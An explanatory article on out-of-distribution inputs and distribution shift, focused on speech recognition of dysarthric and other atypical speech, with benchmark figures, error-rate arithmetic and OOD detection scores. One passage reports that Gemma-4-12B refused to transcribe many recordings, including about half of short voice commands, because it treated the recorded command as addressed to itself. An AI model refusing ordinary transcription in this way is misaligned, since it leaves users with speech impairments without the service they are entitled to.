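# Inputs unlike the training data: how deployed AI systems handle them and how operators are told

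## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

A machine-learning system learns rules from a set of examples, called the training data, and applies them to the inputs its users supply. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use. A single input unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input or, more plainly, an unfamiliar one. Speech recognisers receive such inputs when a stroke has affected the speaker's speech, and image classifiers receive them when fog obscures the camera's view. The system usually still returns an answer in the usual format, often with the usual confidence.

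Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, give an example from dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes articulation imprecise and that cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke can cause. The speaker said "what Apple trading at", the sort of question about a share price that people put to a voice assistant. The recogniser's transcript read "what Apple trained at". The wrong word carried a confidence of 0.96, on a scale where 1 means that the recogniser put all its probability on one candidate and 0 means that it spread the probability evenly over its vocabulary. The correct words on either side, "Apple" and "at", scored 0.93 and 0.94, so a program that looked for the weakest word in the sentence would have picked "Apple". (The scores are not worthless on such speech. In another of the paper's examples "refills"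 came out as "rafelles", with a confidence of only 0.61.)

### What can change between training and use

The standard definition comes from Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, who found six other names for the same idea in the literature. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label, meaning the right answer: the word that someone spoke, or the object in the photograph. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the frequency of every pairing of the two. Shift occurs when the joint distribution in training differs from the one in use:

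$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ factors as either $P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$ or $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$, and the common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

**Changed inputs**, or covariate shift, means that the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the probability of each label given an input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a dataset-checking library, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. The correct label for a truck is the same in fog, but the detector's training data included few trucks in fog.

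**Changed class frequencies**, also called label shift or prior probability shift, occur when $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets. When its developers tested it on equal numbers of both, nine in ten of its alarms were correct. In use, only one image in a hundred shows a target. Among a thousand images, the classifier finds nine of the ten targets and raises 99 false alarms on the other 990 images. Only one alarm in twelve is then correct, even though each image looks like those in training.

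**Changed meaning** (concept shift) occurs when the same input now calls for a different answer. DataEval's example is a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another. Dysarthria can also change which word a sound stands for. According to *NUVA* (2021), which describes a system for checking the speech of people with aphasia, articulation errors in dysarthria tend to follow a consistent pattern, so one speaker may have trouble with every word that begins with "s". If that speaker's "s" comes out close to a "t", the sound "tea" may mean "sea".

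An input can belong to a class that is absent from the training data. DataEval's *Out of distribution data* gives the example of a training dataset of people running and a new input of a person walking. Formally, this is an extreme change in class frequency, from zero to a positive value. In practice it is a separate problem, because the model has no output for the correct class, and reweighting its existing outputs cannot create one.

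Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both factors change at once because they considered them rarer and, in 2012, impossible to solve. According to DataEval, however, real shifts often mix several kinds. Atypical speech (speech that differs from most training recordings because of a condition such as dysarthria, aphasia or stuttering) fits DataEval's description. A dysarthric speaker produces sounds that are rare in the training data and also uses some familiar sounds for unfamiliar words. Aphasia, a disorder of finding and using words, adds a further difficulty because, according to *NUVA*, one person's errors can vary within the same day, which leaves no stable pattern to learn.

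Even clearly defined categories can be hard to apply. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate changed inputs with two bell curves, one for each class, and slide one curve towards the other, which moves the best dividing line between the classes. But that line depends only on $P(y \mid x)$, so $P(y \mid x)$ must have changed too, and the example is not a pure change of inputs by their own definition.

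Operators cannot always tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under the assumptions it makes, data alone cannot separate changed inputs from changed class frequencies. Operators also need to know what causes what. Moreno-Torres and colleagues contrast medical diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms, with card fraud, where the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. A hospital in a bad influenza season can reasonably assume that influenza looks the same as last year and is only more common, but a bank with a new kind of customer cannot make a similar assumption.

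### One strange input or a drifting population

A shift is a property of many inputs, but an operator often has to decide about a single input. DataEval therefore has separate tools for drift detection and OOD detection. Drift detection compares a batch of incoming data with the training data to test whether both could come from the same distribution. OOD detection scores each input individually.

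A drift test and an OOD detector cannot replace each other. If one caller in ten thousand has severe dysarthria, the batch statistics barely move and the drift test passes, but that caller may get nonsense all day. In the case of the classifier with the 99 false alarms, an OOD detector has nothing to flag because each image is ordinary, and only a count over many images reveals the change. A single unfamiliar input can go to a person, whereas a drifting population needs new training data, a new threshold or a different system.

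### Why confidence stays high far from the training data

Most classifiers end in a function called the softmax. The network computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ that it has learned, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

A softmax classifier's probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, with no share left for "none of these". They depend only on the gaps between the classes' scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying all three scores by five raises the top class to 99.3%, though the input may resemble none of the three classes.

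Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks will make a highly confident prediction for almost any input that is scaled up far enough. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. As an input is scaled up, away from the origin, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There each score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate gains a lead that grows without limit (ties are possible but very unlikely). The softmax probability of that class therefore approaches 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to lower confidence, only delays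 this.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, but pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and then showed it pictures of house numbers. Its confidence in its top class averaged 0.80 on the house numbers, compared with 0.95 on test photographs of the animals and vehicles. Confidence spread evenly over the ten classes would have been 0.10 for each.

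Training does little to prevent high confidence on inputs unlike the training data. The usual training loss is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training examples, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Other inputs do not affect this loss, so the network's outputs for them are a by-product. To test this, Hein and colleagues added a second term to the loss that penalised high confidence on artificial noise images. Confidence fell on images that looked very different from the training set, from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.33 on house numbers, while the error rate on ordinary test photographs stayed at 8.87%. Confidence hardly changed (0.764 before, 0.761 after) on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training set but show other kinds of object.

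High confidence far from the training data thus results from design choices. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ordinary network and adds an extra class to the softmax, designed to dominate the original classes as inputs move away from the training data.

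These results concern fairly simple classifiers, and the theorem does not cover current speech recognisers because they are not piecewise linear. Speech recognisers can also be overconfident, however. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) mixed speech-like noise into recordings and ran them through a medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Its confidence tracked its accuracy reasonably well until the noise was some 5 to 10 decibels louder than the speech. Beyond that, 10 to 20% of all tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong and had a confidence above 0.7. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for dysarthric speech, because dysarthria differs from loud noise.

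### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

AI systems sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and get familiar ones wrong. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) reports a September 2025 test of eight commercial services on recordings of eight speakers with dysarthria. The makers have since replaced some of the models. Across all eight services, 87.2% of the transcripts for mild dysarthria had no wrong words. For severe dysarthria, only 9.9% had none, and another 27.8% reached the maximum error of 100%.

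| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues labels a test photograph of a kind it has learned correctly (about 91% of cases). | The same network mislabels a photograph from the same source (about 9% of cases). |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A speaker with moderate dysarthria says "But he always answers, 'Banana oil!'" and Whisper transcribes every word. | A speaker with severe dysarthria says "The misguided souls have lost their way" and GPT-4o returns "The soldiers have lost." |

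The wrong transcript in the last cell is fluent English, so a reader who had not heard the recording would have no reason to question it. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would let through all the errors in the cell above and would also stop "Banana oil".

The row labels are uncertain. Alsayegh and Masood did not train or adapt any service on their speakers, but the services' makers may already have trained on some of the recordings, which come from TORGO, a public research collection available since 2012. Outsiders usually have to infer from the kind of input whether it is unfamiliar to a commercial system.

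### Provider, operator and end user

The provider is the organisation that builds a system or puts it on the market. The operator, called the "deployer" in EU law, is the organisation or person that runs the system and is responsible for its use. The end user is the person who speaks to it or otherwise relies on its output. For example, if a clinic gives its patients a dictation app that contains a commercial speech recogniser, the company that sells the recogniser is the provider of the recogniser, the clinic is the operator, and the patients are the end users.

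The provider has the training data and the internal scores. It can retrain the model, add a "none of these" class, or decide whether customers see the model's confidence. But it does not know this clinic's patients or what they meant to say.

The clinic, as operator, knows its patients and can check transcripts against recordings. It can choose between services, send doubtful transcripts to staff and change the instructions that some models accept. In tests by Alsayegh and Masood, a short instruction to transcribe the English speech verbatim cut GPT-4o Mini's word error rate on severe dysarthria from 66% to about 55%, but it did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The clinic cannot inspect the training data, and it may not be able to keep the model from changing. Alsayegh and Masood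 warn that commercial services change without version guarantees, and they advise practitioners to check current performance before deployment.

The patient knows at once what the system should have heard but has the fewest ways to correct it. *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties* (Mills, Kernohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with Parkinson's have complained of having to repeat themselves and of smart speakers that time out before they have finished. Users can speak louder or more slowly, and on Amazon's devices they can switch on a setting that allows more time. The paper also describes a hypothetical user whose speaker replies "Sorry, I didn't get that" to about half of his requests, which at least prompts him to try again. A mistaken transcription such as "what Apple trained at" may come without any such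 prompt, and the clinic and the provider learn of the error only if the user reports it or somebody listens to the recording.

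## Measuring performance outside the training data: atypical speech

A clinic that wants to measure how often a recogniser gets its patients' speech wrong needs recordings of similar speakers and a correct transcript of each, called the reference. The procedure has seven steps, and several involve a choice that can change the measured error rate by more than the difference between two competing products.

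1. Recruit speakers with the same conditions as the intended users, at the same severities. None of them should have contributed to the system's training data.
2. Have them say sentences that are also absent from the training data, in the form that users will need, such as short commands or dictated messages.
3. Decide whether the reference should contain every sound the speaker made or only the message the speaker intended.
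4. Apply the same transcript normalisation to the reference and the output, so that capitals and punctuation do not count as errors.
5. Compute the error rate of each recording and average it within groups of similar severity.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling speakers.
7. Read the worst transcripts and count invented text separately.

### Word error rate by hand

Suppose someone says "turn on the kitchen light" and the transcript reads "turn on the chicken fight please". Two words are wrong ("chicken" for "kitchen", "fight" for "light"), none is missing and one is extra. With $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions, $I$ insertions and $N$ words in the reference, the word error rate is

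$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} = \frac{2 + 0 + 1}{5} = 60\%$$

Because $N$ counts only the words in the reference, enough insertions push the rate above 100%. Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025) give an example in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*. A recogniser transcribed "open Duolingo" as "open gulamnba", which is one error in two words, or 50%. They then asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to correct the transcript, and it returned "open gulamnba corrected text open gym NBA". That is one substitution and five insertions against the two-word reference, or 300%.

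A single transcript can distort an average error rate. In the September 2025 test by Alsayegh and Masood, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, an error rate of roughly 50,000%. That transcript alone would have added about 176 percentage points to the service's mean over the 284 recordings of severe dysarthria. Alsayegh and Masood therefore capped each recording's error rate at 100%. The cap limits how much one recording can affect the mean, but it also gives an empty transcript the same score as one with four thousand invented words.

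Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, so a near miss counts as a smaller error than a completely wrong word. It also works for Mandarin, where WER makes little sense because, as Muller, Roberts and colleagues point out in *CANDOR* (2026), written Mandarin does not mark where words end.

How testers normalise transcripts affects the word error rate (WER). Alsayegh and Masood used a program that expands contractions and turns number words into digits, so "he's nearly 93" counts as a perfect match for "he is nearly ninety-three". Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, used a simpler program to keep fillers and repeated words. That program doesn't convert numbers, so "20 percent environmental" scored a WER of 33% against "twenty percent environmental". Neither choice is wrong, but two error rates are comparable only if the testers normalised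 the transcripts in the same way.

### Eight commercial services on dysarthric speech

Alsayegh and Masood tested their eight services on 732 recordings from TORGO. Two of the speakers had mild dysarthria, two moderate and four severe. The table gives the mean WER of each service when it received no written instruction.

| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
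| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

The leading services had error rates of about 1 to 2% on mild dysarthria, close to their performance on typical speech. On severe dysarthria, every service's error rate exceeded 51%. The ranking also changed with severity, so a buyer who tested only mildly affected speakers would pick GPT-4o, which was 8 percentage points worse than AssemblyAI on the severe group. A product's label isn't much of a guide either, since Deepgram's medical version did slightly worse than its general one on mild and moderate dysarthria and no better on severe.

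Error rates varied widely among speakers in the same group. The average WER across the eight services was 49.3% for one severely affected speaker and 77.5% for another. Four such speakers are too few to establish which of two services with similar error rates is better. The test also excluded utterances shorter than three words, so it provides no evidence about commands such as "stop".

Alsayegh and Masood tried three instructions on the two GPT-4o models and the two Gemini models, including the short one that helped GPT-4o Mini. A long one described dysarthric speech and asked for a verbatim English transcript, and the third was the long one without its sentence against guessing. On severe dysarthria, the long instruction cut GPT-4o's WER from 60.1% to 52.9%, and the other two did nearly as well (54.5% with the short one and 53.1% with the third). The Gemini models showed no consistent gain.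 Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on mild dysarthria, but the long instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER on moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%.

The cause is probably a fault specific to the OpenAI models. Without an instruction, GPT-4o sometimes produced fluent text in the wrong language. For example, it transcribed "Usually minus several buttons" as "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. An automatic check found such output in 38 of the 284 severe recordings for GPT-4o and 54 for GPT-4o Mini, but in no more than two for either Gemini model. All three instructions asked for English, and each cut the OpenAI counts to 11 or fewer. If 27 of GPT-4o's transcripts went from 100% error to about 50%, its mean error would fall by almost 5 points, which is most of the 7-point improvement. So the instruction mainly made the model write in the right language and probably did little to help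 it recognize slurred sounds.

### What the 2026 models change

OpenAI and Google have since released successors to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The closest newer evidence is *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026). It tested 25 speech recognisers and audio-language models (language models that accept sound as well as text) on recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, a large American collection of speech by people who have Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or have had a stroke.

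Qwen3-ASR, a 2026 recogniser from Alibaba, had the lowest WER at 13.4%. Whisper large-v3, from 2023 and the only system in both tests, had 14.4%, and Cohere Transcribe, from March 2026, had 14.5%. The newer models therefore improved on Whisper by about one percentage point at best. These figures look far better than the TORGO ones because the speakers were less affected. Only 21 of the 11,218 recordings came from people with severe impairment, and none came from people who had had a stroke. Errors still rose sharply with severity in all the models. Moure and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, so their results do not show how the current commercial successors handle severe dysarthria.

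They also extended the prompt experiment by giving ten audio-language models the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's ratings of, for example, how imprecise the consonants were. Nine models either barely changed or got worse. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3, whose error rate fell from 49.5% to about 16%, but only because the fuller instruction made it transcribe the audio instead of describing it. On the two models they examined more closely, random text of the same length did almost as much harm as the clinical profile, and a false profile worked no better than the true one. The models were evidently not using the clinical information. As with GPT-4o, an instruction could correct the form of the output, but it did not make the speech easier to recognise.

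Clinical prompts also raised the share of recordings that Google's Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe from 2.4% to about 24%. An average WER would not reveal this failure. The model refused 52% of short voice-assistant commands, with replies such as "I cannot fulfill this request", because it treated the recorded command as addressed to itself.

### New speakers and new sentences

If some of the test material was in the training data, the measured error rate will be too low. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) show how much this can matter in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*. For a challenge on Speech Accessibility Project data, they fine-tuned Parakeet, a public recogniser from NVIDIA, on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. Their best entry had a character error rate of 7.81% on the organisers' hidden test set, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline.

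To find out who benefited, they tested one fine-tuned Parakeet model on 124 new speakers, sorted into four groups by how many errors Whisper made on them. They used Whisper only for this sorting and compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. Sorting by Parakeet's own errors would have put speakers on whom it happened to do badly in the worst group, making its score there look worse than it should. The last column below is calculated from their error rates for all recordings, most of which repeat sentences from the training data.

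| Whisper's CER on the speaker | CER before, new sentences | CER after, new sentences | Errors removed, new sentences | Errors removed, all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% | 56% |
| 5–15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% | 61% |
| 15–30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% | 61% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% | 71% |

On new sentences, fine-tuning removed 20% of the errors for the mildest group and 41% for the most severe group, for whom nearly a third of the characters were still wrong. On the full set of recordings, the reductions were 56% and 71%, which overstates the benefit for new sentences.

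New speakers had a CER of 2.58% on sentences that other people had said in the training data and 6.42% on new ones. The original Parakeet did worse on the seen sentences (16.18%) than on the new ones (9.89%), so the seen sentences weren't easier in themselves. Length explains part of the gap, since many of the repeated sentences are short commands. When Nguyen and colleagues matched the recordings by length, the CER was still lower on seen sentences (4.89%) than on new ones (8.32%). They call this an association, not a causal effect, because the two sets of recordings differ in other ways too. Known speakers had a CER of 5.02% on new sentences, so in this test having the sentence in the training data was associated with a larger drop in errors than having the speaker there.

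A program needs to check for both overlaps. Muller and colleagues, who assembled 61 speech collections in 17 languages, run a mandatory check for speakers who appear in both training and test data. The check had earlier caught dozens of them. Different collections reuse the same speaker codes, so a program that merges the collections can treat two people as one.

### Counting people and naming the scale

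Recordings by the same person resemble each other, so even a thousand of them show little about how well a system will recognize the next patient's speech. To measure uncertainty properly, an evaluator draws a new list of speakers at random from those tested, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the error rate from all their recordings. After a couple of thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% interval. Nguyen and colleagues did this for 508 recordings by four people who had had strokes, and found a character error rate (CER) of 8.6%, with an interval from 3.0% to 17.2%. Muller and colleagues had 7,492 recordings of dysarthric Mandarin from only seven speakers, one of whom supplied 5,443 of the recordings. Their CER of 33.7% has an interval from 17% to 60%. Resampling recordings instead of speakers would have made this estimate look far more precise than data from seven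 people allows.

Reports also need to break results down by severity and name the severity scale. TORGO's labels came with the collection and do not rest on a standard clinical test, while Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by Whisper's errors. Muller and colleagues found severity labels in only 15 of their 61 collections. Those 15 used five kinds of clinical instrument, plus model-generated labels, and no validated conversion between them exists, so speech labelled "mild" in one paper may be "moderate" in another.

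A small test panel will tend to underestimate a system's error rate if it contains few of the hardest speakers. For Nguyen and colleagues' best entry trained without their 41-person panel, the character error rate (CER) on the hidden test set was 1.29 times that on the panel. When they reweighted the panel to match the mix of conditions in the hidden sets, its CER rose from 6.09% to 6.79%, so the mix may explain some of the difference but not all. They also tried many other changes to the system, several of which made no difference on average but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers.

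Synthetic speech is a poor substitute for recordings of real patients. The Mandarin recogniser of Muller and colleagues had a character error rate of 4.7% on synthetic speech from the pipeline that had helped produce its training data, and 33.7% on real dysarthric speech. They also found that their test software had been skipping files it could not open. In eight languages, it had dropped the real dysarthric recordings and scored only the remaining files, without warning. Comparing the number of files scored with the number supplied would catch this.

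### Verbatim or intended transcripts

People who stutter may repeat or stretch sounds, so one recording can have two correct transcripts. A verbatim transcript might read "you're you're you're a bully", and a transcript of the intended words "you're a bully". Someone dictating a letter wants the intended words, but a speech therapist assessing the stutter needs the verbatim transcript.

Toyin and colleagues ran 11 models on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter and scored every output against both the verbatim and the intended transcript. NVIDIA's CTC model had the lowest WER on verbatim transcripts (17.2%) but only the fifth lowest on intended ones (27.4%). NVIDIA's Canary ranked first on intended transcripts (13.9%) and second on verbatim ones (22.0%). Whisper large-v3 ranked second on intended transcripts and third on verbatim ones.

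The models' designs may explain this pattern. A CTC model picks each piece of text mainly from the sound at that moment, so repetitions tend to stay in the transcript. Canary and Whisper also use the words they have already produced, which favours fluent sentences. SpeechBrain's Transformer is an exception, because it works in the same way as Canary but did worse on intended transcripts (72.6%) than on verbatim ones (62.1%). Models that favour fluent text can also get the words wrong. When one speaker stuttered on "therapy" in "I had therapy", Canary returned "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

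Moure and colleagues follow the Speech Accessibility Project's convention of scoring each output against two references and keeping the lower error. This avoids penalising a system for a legitimate choice of style. However, a therapist could not tell from this score whether the system preserves repetitions, and would need the verbatim score on its own.

### When scores for meaning help

Word error rate (WER) penalizes a system equally for transcribing "medication" as "medicine" or as "celebration". Meaning-based scores are meant to distinguish between such errors. BERTScore, a common one, uses a language model to represent the words in the output and the reference transcript as lists of numbers, then measures how similar those lists are.

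BERTScore adds little to word error rate (WER) for a general picture of how well a service works. Alsayegh and Masood found a rank correlation of −0.95 between the two measures, where −1 would mean that they rank the transcripts identically from best to worst. Of 1,857 transcripts with a WER of 50% or more, only 23 had a BERTScore of at least 70 out of 100.

WER and BERTScore can rank two systems differently when their results are close. On severe dysarthria, GPT-4o had a lower WER than Deepgram Nova-3 (60.1% against 64.0%) but a worse BERTScore (29.3 against 32.3). The wrong-language transcripts are a plausible reason, since they can push BERTScore below zero, while WER is capped at 100%.

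Meaning-based scores help most with individual transcripts that have a very high WER. Phukon and colleagues show one that repeats so many sounds that its WER is 255.56%, although a reader can still follow it. But BERTScore can give high scores to sentences with different meanings. It gave 0.87 out of 1 to the pair "The project deadline is flexible" and "The project deadline is not flexible". In the stuttering test, it gave 0.84 to "your your bullet" as a transcript of "you're a bully".

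Phukon and colleagues therefore combined BERTScore, similarity of sound, and a model's estimate of whether the transcript and the reference imply each other, which is meant to catch contradictions. The combined score correlated at 0.89 with the ratings of six people, higher than any of its parts, though on only 100 transcripts. For choosing a dictation service, WER is usually enough. If a transcript will trigger an action or be used to speak for the patient, people should also read a sample for meaning, paying particular attention to negations and names. All these scores need a reference transcript, so operators cannot use them to check live transcripts.

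### Invented text

Some transcripts contain words with no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these hallucinations were harmful, for example describing violence or implying a false authority. Hallucinations were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

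Later work has clarified the role of silence and noise. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that the rate rises noticeably for files longer than 30 seconds, and that changing Whisper's settings helps only a little.

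Retraining can help more. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues identified. The model did repeat text in a loop on 10 of them, and its developers removed these loops by deleting any word or word fragment shorter than 50 milliseconds.

Newer recognisers differ in how they fail. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) describes a test that masked 30% of the audio and counted the words each system added. Whisper large-v3 added 10,365 words, 35% of them in repetition loops. IBM's Granite models added between 7,689 and 10,187, about half of them in loops, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3 models produced almost no loops. The Qwen3 models may still have invented text, since a fluent invented sentence would not count as a loop. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that Whisper is no longer the most accurate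 recogniser but remains in production, so the older findings still matter to operators.

A second model that corrects transcripts can add its own invented text, as the "gym NBA" example showed. In that experiment, GPT-4's corrections lowered the WER of a recogniser fine-tuned on dysarthric speech from 31.1% to 24.3% but raised Whisper's from 34.7% to 41.0%. Corrections that failed often did so because GPT-4 had invented a long passage.

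There is no standard way to count inventions. Moure and colleagues count every transcript with an uncapped WER above 100%. Without clinical prompts, the rates for the ten audio-language models they tested ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral-Small to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3, largely because of an unwanted preamble in the latter's output. This rule would wrongly flag the readable transcript with a WER of 255.56%. It would also miss a six-word invention in an otherwise correct 40-word answer, because the invention adds only 15 points to the WER. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), a paper from AssemblyAI, instead counts runs of several consecutive errors per hour of audio. This method can catch the six-word invention, but it also counts skipped phrases.

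Reading the transcripts is therefore hard to avoid. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), which tested recognisers on older Dutch speakers, printed ten of its 50 worst transcripts, and five of them had no clear link in sound or meaning to what the person had said. An operator can automate part of this check by adding recordings of silence, music and room noise to the test, because any text produced from them is an error. For patients with aphasia, the test should also include recordings with the pauses left in.

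## Detecting a single unfamiliar input

A live recording has no reference transcript, so a clinic needs another sign that the output may be wrong. An OOD detector provides one by computing a score for the input and flagging the input if the score is below a threshold. From here on, a high score always means a familiar input.

Developers can set the threshold without any unfamiliar examples. Suppose they have 2,000 recordings of typical speech that weren't used in training. They score the recordings and put the threshold just above the 100th lowest score, so that 95% pass. Recordings from the training set would make the threshold too strict, because models tend to give higher scores to examples they were trained on. This procedure sets the rate of false alarms on familiar inputs but doesn't control how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches.

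### Four scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the highest softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Networks are often very confident about inputs unlike their training data, but a detector can still use that confidence if it tends to be higher for familiar inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its confidence averaged 91%. Even so, a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

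The softmax depends only on the gaps between the class scores $f_k$, called logits, and discards their overall height. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argued that the height carries information, and used the negative energy as a score:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

An input's negative energy is the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits, which is close to the largest logit when one class leads clearly. Training tends to raise it for familiar inputs by pushing up the logit of the correct class. The logarithm of the network's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, is the largest logit minus the negative energy. Both tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained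 on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a photograph from that dataset and 0.99 on a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. However, familiar inputs aren't guaranteed to have higher negative energy, because the training loss doesn't change if all of an input's logits rise by the same amount.

The other two scores use the network's features, the list of numbers $z$ that it computes just before the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes each class $c$ by the mean $\mu_c$ of its training features. A single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

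$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = -\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and an input differs from the nearest class mean by 2 on both, the first feature adds $(2/2)^2 = 1$ to the squared distance and the second adds $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$.

This treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops that assumption. It scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest training example, $z_{(k)}$:

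$$s_{\text{neighbour}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

When $k$ is greater than one, a single odd training example cannot make a strange input look familiar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for every example in a reference set and uses a high quantile of those distances as the threshold. With 10,000 examples and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest distance.

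| Score | What the operator needs from the provider |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | The output probabilities |
| Energy | The logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | The features of each new input, plus class means and a covariance matrix computed from labelled training data |
| Nearest neighbours | The features of each new input, plus the stored features of training examples (no labels) |

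If a speech service returns only text and a confidence for each word, its customers can use only the first score. They can't calculate the energy from the probabilities, because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. A provider could support the two distance scores by releasing means or stored features without releasing the recordings.

### Two scores on the same logits

Suppose a classifier trained to recognize cats, dogs and trucks receives four photographs and produces the invented logits below. For the first photograph, the highest softmax probability is $1/(1+e^{-5}+e^{-6}) = 99.1\%$, and the negative energy is $\log(e^{12}+e^{7}+e^{6}) = 12.01$.

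| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Highest softmax probability | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat (familiar) | 12, 7, 6 | 99.1% | 12.01 |
| A cat beside a dog (familiar) | 12, 11.5, 6 | 62.2% | 12.48 |
| An unfamiliar object that weakly resembles a cat | 6, 1, 0 | 99.1% | 6.01 |
| An unfamiliar object that resembles all three classes equally | 12, 12, 12 | 33.3% | 13.10 |

With a threshold of 90%, the softmax score flags the last photograph, misses the third and wrongly flags the cat beside the dog. With a threshold of 8, the energy score flags the third photograph but misses the last. No threshold on either score separates the two familiar photographs from the two unfamiliar ones.

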